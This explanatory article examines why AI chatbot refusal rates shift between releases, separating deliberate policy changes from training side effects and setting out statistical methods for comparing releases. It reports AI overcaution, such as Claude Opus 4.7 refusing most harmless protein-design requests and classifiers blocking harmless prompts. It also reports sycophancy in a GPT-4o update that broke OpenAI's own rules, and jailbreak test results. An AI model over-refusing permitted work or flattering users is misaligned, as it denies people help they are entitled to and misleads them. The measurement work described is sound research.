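# Policy Decisions and Training Side Effects as Causes of Changes in AI Refusals

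## What a change in refusals is and what can cause one

The AI models behind chatbots refuse some requests, and how much they refuse changes from one release to the next. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it would let verified adults get erotic text from its chatbot, ChatGPT, but in March 2026 it put the plan on hold indefinitely without having released the feature, according to AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexualized text, though the company had not announced a decision to reduce these refusals. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document OpenAI released with the model, reports the change as a finding of internal testing.

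A change in refusals may or may not result from a policy decision, and a policy decision can leave refusals unchanged. When a model answers a request it refused last month, or refuses one it used to answer, users can only guess whether a policy decision was the cause.

### Over-refusal and under-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a request that the developer's own rules allow. OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. Under these rules, the model should write the plan without first demanding an ethical justification, so a model that declined would be over-refusing. Under-refusal means answering a request that the rules require the model to decline, such as a request for instructions for making a bomb.

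Both terms are relative to the developer's rules. If a developer forbids erotica, a chatbot that refuses to write it isn't over-refusing, even if a user believes chatbots should write it. A model can also start over-refusing without any change in its behavior. This happens when the developer loosens a rule but doesn't update the model, which then keeps refusing requests that the new rule allows.

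This is why a falling refusal rate means little until one knows which requests the model has stopped refusing. A new release has improved if it writes tobacco business plans that the old one declined, but it has got worse if it explains how to make bombs. If it answers requests that the developer used to forbid but now allows, it is following the new rules, and whether that is an improvement depends on what one thinks of them.

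It is also hard to change one of the two errors without changing the other. *OPIUM* (2026), a paper on steering (nudging a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs), reports a test that pushed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, toward refusing. Its compliance with harmful requests fell from 32.5% to 14.1%, but its full compliance with harmless requests also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. The paper's own method raised the harmless figure to 61.3%, but harmful compliance rose again to 27.5%, reversing nearly three quarters of the earlier drop. These numbers come from steering a 7-billion-parameter model, so they won't carry over to training a model like ChatGPT. Still, a claim that a model "refuses less" is hard to interpret without both compliance rates.

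What counts as a refusal also varies between studies. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) sorts replies into five types, from direct refusal to full compliance. One of these is partial compliance, which gives general information that the user can't act on, with no "I'm sorry". That paper's user study counts partial compliance as a kind of refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, counts it as compliance and reports a compliance rate of 21%, made up of 17% full and 4% partial. (In another 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request before the model could reply, and the study left those out of its taxonomy.) Counting the partial answers as refusals would lower compliance by four points without any change in any model. A refusal swing is therefore a measurable rise or fall, from one release to another, in how often a model declines a fixed kind of request,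 with refusals counted the same way each time.

### From written rule to reply

A refusal can appear or disappear at any step as a developer writes a policy and builds it into a product. Staff turn the policy into instructions for raters, the people who write or compare replies, and for graders, the models that score replies automatically. Those instructions shape the training examples and rewards, which set the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. The developer then adds a system prompt before the conversation, runs classifiers over requests and replies, and packages everything as a product.

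People decide what the written policy says. Most of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of October 27 that preceded GPT-5.2, consists of direct instructions to the model, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a revision as recent as August 18, 2026. The public text is probably not the whole policy. When it published the first draft, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the draft reflected documentation it already used. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, a newsletter piece on that draft, suggested that the training team already had a document of this kind and likely used it in collecting human feedback. A company can therefore make a decision about refusals and act on it before publishing it. Accidents can also happen at this stage, because two reasonable readers of a vague rule may expect different behaviour. OpenAI lists such ambiguities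 among its reasons for revising the text.

The next step, turning a rule into something that a rater or grader can apply, requires a good deal of interpretation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes this process in detail for a suite that tests models rather than training them, but the translation problem is much the same. The suite has 596 short prompts, each with a rubric that defines compliance in that case. An automated grader (GPT-5 Thinking) reads the Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric, then scores the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7. To check the rubrics, the researchers wrote hypothetical replies, had people label them, and compared the labels with the grader's verdicts. Where the two disagreed, someone had to work out whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was wrong. A developer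 can deliberately change what counts as compliance at this step by rewriting the instructions. But one strict phrase in a rubric could also reward refusals that the policy doesn't require, without any visible change to the policy.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI's May 2025 account of a bad update to its GPT-4o model, describes two stages that follow the initial training on text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal replies written by people or by existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, which are scored, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. When the scores are based on people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The scoring is usually done by a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict which replies people prefer. OpenAI combines reward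 signals from several sources.

Developers choose the training examples and rewards, so a policy decision can change refusals during training. For instance, the GPT-5 system card describes a move from hard refusals to what OpenAI calls safe-completions, a form of training that focuses on whether the output is safe. Training can also change refusals by accident, because nobody knows in advance how several rewards will combine. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* recounts how the GPT-4o update included a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which overpowered the primary rewards and made the model flatter users. Offline tests of the update had looked good. A similar signal could affect refusals, since people presumably don't give them many thumbs up.

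The weights are the one link where nobody decides anything directly. A developer can't open them and edit the line about erotica. It can only change examples and rewards, train again and look at the result, and it may find that the decision hasn't arrived or that something else came with it. OpenAI reportedly had trouble retraining models that it had earlier taught to avoid sexual content, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). OpenAI itself gives four reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec:

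- training lags behind a revised rule (the company tries to write up to three months ahead of its models);
- training inadvertently teaches something that contradicts the rule;
- no training set covers every situation;
- a model gives the right replies in training for the wrong reasons and then goes astray on new requests.

OpenAI often tests many minor adjustments separately and then combines them into a single model, so the combined model may show an effect that none of the adjustments produced on its own.

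It is therefore normal for a model's replies to break its rules some of the time. On Guo and Wolfe's test suite, GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec on 72% of prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts don't mirror real use and the rules have changed since OpenAI trained the older models. But if even the newer model fails to comply on more than one prompt in ten, a single wrong refusal is poor evidence that anyone changed the rules.

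The remaining links are outside the model. A system prompt is text that the developer places ahead of the user's messages, and changing it requires no training. A classifier is a separate model that flags or blocks a request or a reply before the user gets an answer. People write the prompt and set the classifier's threshold, so they can readily use either to carry out a decision. Both can also have unintended effects. A sentence added to the prompt for one purpose can make the model cautious about something else, and a classifier can block harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. OpenAI responded to the drop in GPT-5.2 Instant's refusals with a change outside the model, adding what it calls system-level safeguards in ChatGPT.

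Product settings determine which of these layers apply to which users. OpenAI applies extra content protections to users it knows are minors, covering gore and romantic role play, among other things. When it released GPT-5.2, it was starting to extend these protections to accounts that an age-prediction model classifies as under 18. A chatbot can therefore refuse a request from one account and answer it from another using the same weights. An adult misclassified as under 18 will also see new refusals, even though neither the rules for adults nor the chatbot's weights have changed.

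### Four labels and their tests

Each refusal swing gets one of four labels.

- Deliberate: by the time of release the developer had recorded a decision that names the content and the direction, more of it or less.
- Side effect: the developer calls the change unintended, or the change contradicts the developer's written rule.
- Mixed: the developer decided the direction of the change but not its size or its scope.
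- Unexplained: the record doesn't settle it.

The test for "deliberate" has a deadline because a company can turn an accident into a rule after the fact. When training has taught a model something that contradicts the Model Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and fixes it by adjusting either the behaviour or the Spec. That is sensible, but a rule that appears two months after the release shows only that the company is willing to accept the change, not that it intended it. The decision also has to specify the content, because "more helpful" or "fewer lectures" would fit almost any drop in refusals. Finally, refusals must actually have changed. The plan for erotic text specified both content and direction, but it still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), so there is no change to classify.

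For side effects, contradiction with a written rule is the more useful half of the test because it doesn't depend on what the company admits. The GPT-4o update meets this condition because it made the model sycophantic despite the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out. The same brief adds that OpenAI went ahead despite recognized issues. So a contradiction shows that a change wasn't policy, but people at the company may still have expected it. If a model's behavior conflicts with a newer rule only because training was never brought in line with that rule, the behavior hasn't changed.

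People are most likely to disagree about whether a change is mixed or unexplained. With GPT-5.3 Instant, in March 2026, OpenAI set out to reduce unnecessary dead ends and caveats. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) also reports a regression on disallowed sexual content but doesn't give a cause. The change would be mixed if the effort to reduce refusals also caused the regression, so that refusals fell more than OpenAI wanted. That may well be what happened, but two changes in one release can have separate causes, so "unexplained" is the safer label without evidence that one led to the other.

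A developer's own account of whether a change was intended needs checking, because either answer can be convenient, even if it is true. A company may prefer to call a change deliberate if the looser model turns out to be popular, or if it doesn't want to admit that it didn't expect the change. A company under attack may prefer to call the change a bug, because then it doesn't have to defend it as a decision.

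In the GPT-5.2 card, the Instant model's score on a test with jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a model out of refusing, fell from 0.976 to 0.878, where 1 would mean no forbidden content in any reply. OpenAI blamed some of the errors on the automated grader and called the rest a regression, in some cases, on requests for illicit help. This is plausible, since graders do make mistakes, but OpenAI didn't publish the split, so an outsider can't tell whether the model accounts for most of the drop or very little of it. The card also describes the new models as generally on par with the old ones or better, yet the Instant model's score fell from 0.897 to 0.802 for hateful content and from 0.836 to 0.770 for harassment. OpenAI notes that the scores vary somewhat from run to run and that it picked hard cases on purpose, but the description still understates these declines.

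A claim that refusals did not change also calls for caution when it rests on an old test. By the time of GPT-5, recent models scored almost perfectly on OpenAI's standard set of forbidden requests, and the company wrote that the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes.

However, OpenAI chose to disclose the drop in refusals of sexualized text, which a company determined to hide its accidents would have left out. Admissions that make a company look bad deserve more trust than a label that happens to excuse it.

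## Confirming that refusals changed and finding the layer that changed

Before asking why a new release refuses more or less than the old one, one has to establish that it does. Complaints from users don't settle this, because few people put the same request to both releases. A sound comparison goes in this order:

1. Choose the prompts before seeing any replies, and send the same ones to both releases.
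2. Call each release by its dated snapshot, a fixed version that stays available for later tests, and test both in the same period.
3. Use the same system prompt for both.
4. Send every prompt several times.
5. Have one judge, with one definition of refusal, label all the replies.
6. Score harmless and harmful prompts separately.
7. Compare the releases prompt by prompt with a paired test.

### Prompts, versions and repeats

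Choosing the prompts in advance matters because refusals are partly random. If a tester tries the new release only on requests that the old one refused, the new release will answer some that the old one refused only by chance, so it will look more permissive even if nothing has changed.

The test prompts also need a starting refusal rate that leaves room for a measurable rise or fall. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026), a study of a persuasion technique, first measured how often six commercial models refused 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. On XSTest, an older set of 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording, the models wrote refusals to only 0.4–2.8% of prompts (one to seven), so a later release could stop over-refusing altogether and its score would hardly change. Two newer sets of harmless prompts leave more room for a drop,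 with written refusal rates of 6.2–32.8% on OR-Bench-Hard and 15.2–45.2% on FalseReject, depending on the model. On harmful prompts, the refusal rate can be too high to show an increase. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, refused 98.4% of the prompts in HarmBench, so a stricter successor could score only slightly higher.

A model's public name is often not enough to identify it. Eight of the nine model names in Jordan's study refer to whatever version the provider currently serves, so anyone who repeats the study later will test the version served then. The behaviour behind a name can also change without an announcement. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In late October 2025, the web version of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave ratings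 from 10 to 92. About two weeks later it gave ratings from 70 to 75, although xAI had documented no new version. Through the API, the interface that programs use, the same model averaged 24.8 both times. The study measured ratings, not refusals, but refusals could also change without an announcement.

Retesting the old snapshot alongside the new one can help distinguish changes in the weights from changes elsewhere. If the old snapshot now refuses more than it did at its release, something outside its weights has changed and may also be affecting the new release.

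A system prompt can change a model's refusal rate enough to hide other causes. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of biology requests, included a side experiment with 36 prompts and four system settings. Amazon's Nova Pro refused nothing in three of the settings, but it refused 86.7% of the time in the fourth, where the system prompt told it to refuse when in doubt. A tester comparing two releases with different system prompts could easily mistake such a difference for a difference between the models.

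Refusals also vary at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that asking only once gives the wrong result for 7.6% of prompts, and recommends asking at least three times for a benchmark and ten or more times before a deployment decision. Setting the temperature (the control for randomness) to zero reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it. The rate at which replies flipped between refusing and answering was 7.8% at zero and 19.4% at 1.0. Scarso and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat refused to rate the ethnonationalist claim in 6 of 20 identical runs at temperature zero and gave a score in the other 14.

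It is hard to tell from a small number of runs whether a successor model has changed. In February 2026, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 3 of 20 runs and GPT-5.2 Chat refused in none of 20. If three refusals were distributed at random among those 40 runs, all three would fall on the older model about 12% of the time. The six earlier refusals make a real drop more likely, but the February comparison alone doesn't establish one.

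### Judging the replies

The simplest way to count refusals is to search the replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help with that", but this can overcount or undercount them. A phrase search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, where Jordan's judges found 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, the search gave 7.0% against a judged 11.5%, because that model declines in conversational wording that the list of phrases doesn't cover. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that, on 50 hand-labelled replies, phrase matching caught only 36% of the refusals but never labelled an answer as a refusal.

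The main danger in comparing releases is mistaking a change in style for a change in refusals. If a developer trains its next model to decline in a friendlier tone and without an apology, a phrase search will show fewer refusals even if the new model declines the same requests.

A second AI model usually makes a better judge, provided that it is asked whether a response is a refusal. LlamaGuard-3, a widely used safety classifier, instead labels text as safe or unsafe. As *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, it will therefore pass a polite refusal of a harmless request, and the over-refusal will go uncounted. In that paper's check, the bias varied between models, so subtracting one release's rate from another's can't be relied on to cancel it. LlamaGuard-3 usually understated over-refusal in fine-tuned models, but in the base model it found 3.2%, compared with 0.4% from string matching.

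Changing the judge models partway through a study can produce a false change in refusal rates. Weidener and colleagues had to replace two of their three judge models for the system-prompt experiment because the originals weren't available. One replacement, Writer's Palmyra X5, labelled 58.1% of the replies it judged as "non-responsive", including long technical answers. When that label was counted as a refusal, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 appeared to refuse 93.3% of prompts with no system prompt and 77.2% with one that told it to refuse when in doubt, so the safety instruction seemed to make it more permissive. When the researchers stopped counting "non-responsive" as refusal, the figures became 15.0% and 31.1%, a higher refusal rate with the instruction than without it.

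The definition of refusal can change even when the judges stay the same. *RefusalBench* reports DeepSeek R1's refusal rate on harmless prompts as 0.4% in the main results and 11.9% in the description of the side experiment, probably because the higher figure includes non-responsive replies. The corresponding gap for the Claude models is under two points, so it doesn't invalidate the comparison below.

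The remedy is to keep the replies, because anyone with both the old and new sets could run the same corrected grader on them to check how much a faulty grader contributed to GPT-5.2 Instant's lower safety scores.

### Counting the prompts that flipped

Suppose the old release refuses 30 of 100 prompts and the new one refuses 40. Ten prompts may have flipped from answered to refused, with none going the other way. Or 30 may have flipped to refused and 20 to answered, which looks much more like noise. The overall rates are the same in both cases, so a tester has to compare individual prompts to tell them apart.

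McNemar's test does this by ignoring every prompt on which the releases agree. Call the number of prompts that flipped to refusal *a* and the number that flipped back *b*. If nothing systematic has changed, a flip is equally likely to go either way, and *a* and *b* should be close. The test statistic is

(*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*)

and when nothing systematic has changed it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Ten flips to zero gives 10, which is strong evidence of a real change. Thirty to twenty gives 2, which isn't. With only a handful of flips it is safer to compute the odds directly, as one would for a run of coin tosses.

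A model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again, so five replies to the same prompt aren't five independent pieces of evidence. The cautious approach is to take the majority result for each prompt and run the test on those results.

### Three versions of Claude Opus

The comparison of Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 by Weidener and colleagues follows most of this procedure. The benchmark has 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in a group share a task, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target, and differ only in the target. The target is an ordinary human protein in the harmless version, a protein from a dangerous pathogen in the borderline version, and a toxin or a protein from a specially controlled organism in the dual-use version. Each model got every prompt five times, with the same short system prompt, which doesn't mention safety. Three judge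 models voted on the replies. All three versions of Opus were tested in the same sweep in May 2026.

| Share of prompts refused | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Youden's J | 0.671 | 0.667 | 0.234 |

Between 4.5 and 4.6, the majority result didn't change for any prompt. Three individual trials flipped to refusal and three flipped the other way, which shows how little noise there is in the comparison. Between 4.6 and 4.7, 23 prompts flipped to refusal and none flipped the other way. If flips in either direction were equally likely, all 23 would go in the same direction about once in four million attempts. The trial-level test gives an even more extreme result, with 112 flips to refusal against one the other way and a McNemar statistic of 107, but it treats the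 five replies to each prompt as independent. Prompts about the same kind of task aren't fully independent either, and eight of the 23 concern the design of binding proteins. Even so, chance seems very unlikely to explain the shift toward refusal.

Of the 23 flipped prompts, 21 are harmless. They make up 45% of the 47 harmless prompts, which is close to the 43-point rise in the refusal rate. So Opus 4.7 went from answering certain requests nearly every time to refusing them nearly every time, rather than becoming a little more hesitant about everything.

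The last row of the table is Youden's J, an index from medical testing, calculated here as the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. J is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both kinds equally often. A high overall refusal rate therefore doesn't guarantee a high J. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 94.6% of all prompts in the benchmark and has a J of 0.04, while Grok 4.20 refused 46.3% and has the highest J, 0.79.

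J depends heavily on which prompts are used as the harmful set. The figures above use the dual-use prompts, which keep a legitimate research framing. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a J of 0.13 with those prompts, but 0.92 with 15 prompts written to be unmistakably harmful. Comparisons of J across releases are therefore meaningful only if they use the same harmful set. Also, Anthropic's own rules may not have allowed all of the prompts that the benchmark classifies as harmless.

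### Which layer refused

Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 were tested on the same date, so if Anthropic had tightened a filter that applies equally to all its models, 4.5 and 4.6 would also have refused the extra prompts that 4.7 refused. They didn't, so the change must be specific to 4.7. It could be in that model's weights, or in a filter that Anthropic runs only on 4.7 or sets more strictly for it.

Weidener and colleagues can't separate these layers, and they say so. Of the 2,223 refusals by the four Claude models tested (the three Opus versions and Sonnet 4.6), 2,218, or 99.8%, carry the same reason code, "safety policy". They take this as a sign that Anthropic's service returns a few stock refusals rather than reasoning about each case, and they conclude that their results describe Anthropic's whole access path, which includes the model and any filters around it.

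That conclusion is sound, but the 99.8% is weaker support for it than it seems. When a service returned a notice that it had filtered the content, the researchers' program recorded "direct refusal, safety policy" without consulting a judge. Much of the uniformity may therefore come from this labeling rule. Filters were clearly active, since every Claude refusal of the 15 unmistakably harmful prompts was a filter notice, as were the vast majority in the system-prompt experiment. But explaining the jump at 4.7 would require separate counts, for each version on the main prompts, of filter notices and refusals the model wrote.

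In the system-prompt experiment, both Claude models refused 100% of the borderline and dual-use prompts whatever the system prompt, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of a filter upstream of the model. On the harmless prompts, though, Opus 4.7 refused 83.3% with no system prompt and 100% with one that identified the user as a credentialed researcher. A filter that read only the user's message would not produce this difference, so either the model wrote some of those refusals itself or the filter reads the system prompt too. The evidence is thin, because the experiment had only 12 harmless prompts and two of them could account for the whole difference.

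Jordan separates the layers that can cause a refusal by using the technical data that an API returns with each reply, including the reason the text stopped and a code for any block. There are three layers: a provider's classifier that stops a request before or during the reply, a refusal that the model writes itself, and an output filter that acts on a finished reply. Across all 7,664 prompts, the classifier stopped 794 requests to Claude Opus 5 and the model wrote 790 refusals, so about half of the refusals came from the classifier. The classifier's blocks included 517 prompts that the test sets label harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol had only 146 blocks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had none from an input classifier.

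On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 harmless prompts, the classifier blocked Opus 5 on 17.4% of prompts, and the model wrote refusals to another 6.2%. The classifier therefore causes nearly three quarters of the over-refusals a user would see, and retraining the model to be less cautious would not reduce those.

Leaving out a layer can badly distort a comparison. On OR-Bench-Hard, Opus 5 wrote refusals to 6.2% of prompts, less than a fifth of Haiku 4.5's 32.8%, but its total rises to 23.6% when classifier blocks are included. On HarmBench, counting only written refusals makes Opus 5 look dangerous, because it wrote them for only 59.7% of the harmful prompts, against 98.4% for Haiku 4.5. The classifier blocked another 34.6%, which brings the total for Opus 5 to 94.3%. If a developer moved its checks from the model to a classifier, its policy would seem dramatically looser to anyone reading only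 the model's replies.

Two other layers, the system prompt and routing between models, leave no such code. The system prompt shapes what the model writes, so a refusal it causes looks like any other written refusal, and a service can pass a request to a different model without telling the user. To detect these effects, a tester can compare the same model through different interfaces. Scarso and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1 this way on the ethnonationalist claim. It refused to rate the claim in all 15 runs on the web but rated it 25 in all 20 runs through the API.

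If both interfaces serve the same weights, as the shared version name suggests, the difference must come from something outside the model. The web refusals included an argument that giving a number would lend scientific credibility to a loaded framing, so a classifier that only blocks requests is an unlikely cause. A longer system prompt on the web is a better guess, though Scarso and colleagues found no documentation confirming it.

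The choice of interface would also have affected what a tester concluded about later releases. Opus 4.6 rated the claim on the web without refusing, so someone who tested only there would report that Anthropic's models had gone from always refusing to never refusing. Through the API, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 both gave ratings, so a tester who used only the API would report no change in refusals. Intermediaries can also affect results. Scarso and colleagues stopped using OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, after its ratings differed from those of the providers' own APIs by up to 10 points.

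### A threshold model of refusals

Even when the layer that changed is hidden, the pattern of errors gives some evidence of which one it was. A simple model illustrates this, though nobody has shown that chatbots work this way inside. Suppose the system scores every request for how harmful it appears and refuses when the score is above 1. Scores for harmless requests follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for harmful requests follow a normal curve with mean 2 and the same standard deviation.

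The system refuses a harmless request if the request's score is more than one standard deviation above the mean for harmless requests. It answers a harmful request if the score is more than one standard deviation below the mean for harmful requests. Each happens 15.9% of the time. We now change the system in two different ways.

If the threshold rises to 1.5 and the scores stay the same, the system refuses harmless requests only when they score at least 1.5 standard deviations above their mean, so over-refusal falls to 6.7%. It answers harmful requests that score more than half a standard deviation below their mean, so under-refusal rises to 30.9%. The system is more lenient, but it can still tell the two kinds of request apart as well as before.

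If instead the threshold stays at 1 and the mean for harmful requests falls to 1.5, harmful requests look more like harmless ones. The threshold is again half a standard deviation below the harmful mean, so under-refusal is again 30.9%. Over-refusal stays at 15.9% because the harmless requests have not changed.

| | Over-refusal | Under-refusal | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.68 |
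| Threshold raised to 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 0.62 |
| Harmful mean lowered to 1.5 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 0.53 |

Raising the refusal threshold and becoming worse at recognising harm would give the same result on a test with only harmful prompts. Harmless prompts distinguish the two changes, because their refusal rate falls when the threshold goes up but stays the same when the system has become worse at recognising harm. J falls in both cases, so a lower J alone doesn't show that a model has become worse at recognising harm.

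The idea comes from signal-detection theory, which treats an observer as reporting a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to refusals with two standard formulas. Let *H* be the refusal rate on harmful prompts, *F* the rate on harmless ones, and *z* the function that turns a rate into a number of standard deviations. Then

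*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *d′* is the distance between the two groups of scores, and *c* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. According to the title, changing the system prompt mostly moves *c*.

In the illustration, *d′* starts at 2, stays at 2 when the threshold goes up, and falls to 1.5 when only the harmful mean goes down. The value of *c* rises from 0 to 0.5 when the threshold goes up. It also rises to 0.25 when only the harmful mean goes down, because the midpoint falls from 1 to 0.75 while the threshold stays the same. So a change in *c* can be attributed to the threshold only if *d′* has stayed the same.

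The refusal rate on dual-use prompts was already 100% in the versions before Opus 4.7, so J is 1 minus the refusal rate on harmless prompts, which is 0.667 for Opus 4.6 and 0.234 for Opus 4.7. A lower threshold could produce this whole fall without any loss of ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. The threshold would have to drop by about 1.16 standard deviations in the model's units. Weidener and colleagues call the change a calibration regression, and it certainly is one for a biologist who can no longer get help with a human protein, but their figures don't show that the system has become worse at recognising danger.

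Prompts that both versions refuse every time can't show whether the threshold moved or harmless protein requests began to look more dangerous. If the threshold had stayed where it was and those requests had begun to look more dangerous by the same 1.16 standard deviations, the harmless and dual-use rates would be exactly the same. Separating these explanations would require harmful prompts that Opus 4.6 sometimes answered.

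The borderline prompts come closest to filling that gap. A lower threshold should have raised their refusal rate from 91.5% to about 99.4%, and a change confined to harmless requests should have left it at 91.5%. The actual rate was 96.2%, with a 95% interval from 92.9% to 98.0%, so neither prediction fits. The assumption of a normal curve is probably wrong. The Claude models refused every borderline prompt in seven of the eight task types but only 35% in the eighth, writing analysis scripts, and scores like that don't form a single bell curve. The entire rise also comes from only two prompts.

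Even a clear pattern wouldn't identify the cause. A shifted threshold isn't proof of a deliberate change, nor is poorer discrimination proof of a training accident. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, *d′* barely moved from one generation of DeepSeek's models to the next (1.27 to 1.32), while the threshold shifted clearly toward acting. That shift came with a new model rather than an adjusted filter. Training that rewards slightly more or less caution across the board could cause such a shift, whether or not anyone intended it. Both numbers changed between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in the same test.

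A deliberate decision can also look like poorer discrimination between harmless and dangerous requests. If a company blocks a whole area of biology because it can't reliably pick out the dangerous requests within it, harmless requests in that area will start to draw refusals while those elsewhere don't. The figures for Opus 4.7 would fit such a decision and a training run that made the model overcautious about protein design equally well. Weidener and colleagues describe the change as a tightening of policy but also liken it to the excess caution that training on human preferences can produce, and their data don't support one explanation over the other. What Anthropic had announced about blocking biology requests is better evidence of the cause than any refusal rate.

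## Matching the change to a written decision

Researchers can call a change in refusals deliberate only if they find the written decision behind it. They should read the developer's policies before testing its models, because someone who already knows the test results can read them into the policies. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, is so long that anyone who knows which kinds of refusal became less common can probably find a sentence in it that seems to predict the change.

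### Comparing two versions of a policy

The first step is to make a dated list of everything the developer has published about what its products may produce. For OpenAI, this includes versions of the Model Spec, release notes, system cards, usage policies and notices about who may use which model. The Spec is the easiest of these to compare across versions. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI announced that it was putting the source text in a public repository, where anyone can see what changed. It also said it would stop writing a blog post for every update, so a reader who follows only the blog will miss some.

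The next step is to compare each version with the one before it, line by line, and note which content each change concerns and whether the model should now refuse more or less of it. OpenAI gives every rule an authority level, which matters as well as the wording. Users and developers can't override a rule at the top level, but they can override a default by asking for something else. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to roast them, and the model should generally do it because the rule against abuse ranks below the user's request. If OpenAI moved that rule to the top level without changing its wording, the model would have to refuse.

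Most changed lines have no bearing on refusals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old after OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026. He found that OpenAI had moved or reworded many passages, and judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. Some changes aren't deliberate. The February 2025 version left misalignment out of a list of reasons why a model might pursue the wrong goal, and several readers offered theories about why OpenAI had chosen to omit it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI then explained that the word had dropped out during copy-editing.

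The last step before testing is to predict, in writing, whether refusals for each kind of content will fall, rise or stay the same. The Spec's worked examples should help, because OpenAI says it picks hard prompts near the boundary between what the model should and shouldn't do. But Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples from October 2026 have such obvious answers that readers learn nothing from them about difficult cases. If he is right, a reader can use the text to predict what the model should do with easy requests, which it probably handled correctly before, but not with borderline requests, where a change in refusals is most likely to appear.

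### Comparing content that moved with content that didn't

Suppose a developer announces that its image generator may now draw politicians, and its rules on battle scenes stay the same. The old release refuses 80% of a set of requests for politicians and 40% of a set of requests for battle scenes. The new release refuses 30% of both. Refusals of politicians fell by 50 points, but refusals of battle scenes fell by 10 points without any new rule, so the new release seems to be somewhat more permissive in general. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves the part that is specific to politicians:

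(30 − 80) − (30 − 40) = −40 points

Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. It assumes that without the new rule, refusals of politicians would also have fallen by 10 points. Nobody can observe that directly, but the assumption is more believable if the two refusal rates rose and fell together over several earlier releases.

The model must refuse the comparison content often enough before the change for a drop to be visible. Otherwise, the tester will mistake a general drop in refusals for an effect of the new rule. The comparison content also shouldn't be too similar to the content in the announcement. A model that learns to draw politicians may become more willing to draw other celebrities, even if the developer never decided that it should. Using celebrities as the comparison would then make the effect of the decision look too small. Such a spillover is worth reporting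 because it makes the change a mixed case.

Even a clean result doesn't prove intent, because a training accident can also affect only one kind of content. The argument for a deliberate change depends on the test results matching a prediction that someone else wrote down earlier. One match could be luck, but an accident is a much poorer explanation if the prediction was that refusals would fall for one kind of content, rise for another and stay the same for a third, and the first model trained afterward matches it on all three.

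### The Model Spec in May 2024 and February 2025

The revision of February 12, 2025 was the first major rewrite of the May 2024 draft, and OpenAI announced it as a commitment to intellectual freedom. OpenAI wrote that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. The model should still refuse to give detailed instructions for building a bomb, but OpenAI encouraged it to answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully and without pushing an agenda. Refusals should therefore fall on contested topics and stay the same on bombs. Bomb requests are a poor comparison, though, because a good model already refuses nearly all of them. Sensitive requests that remained forbidden but that models sometimes answered, such as those for private personal data, would work better.

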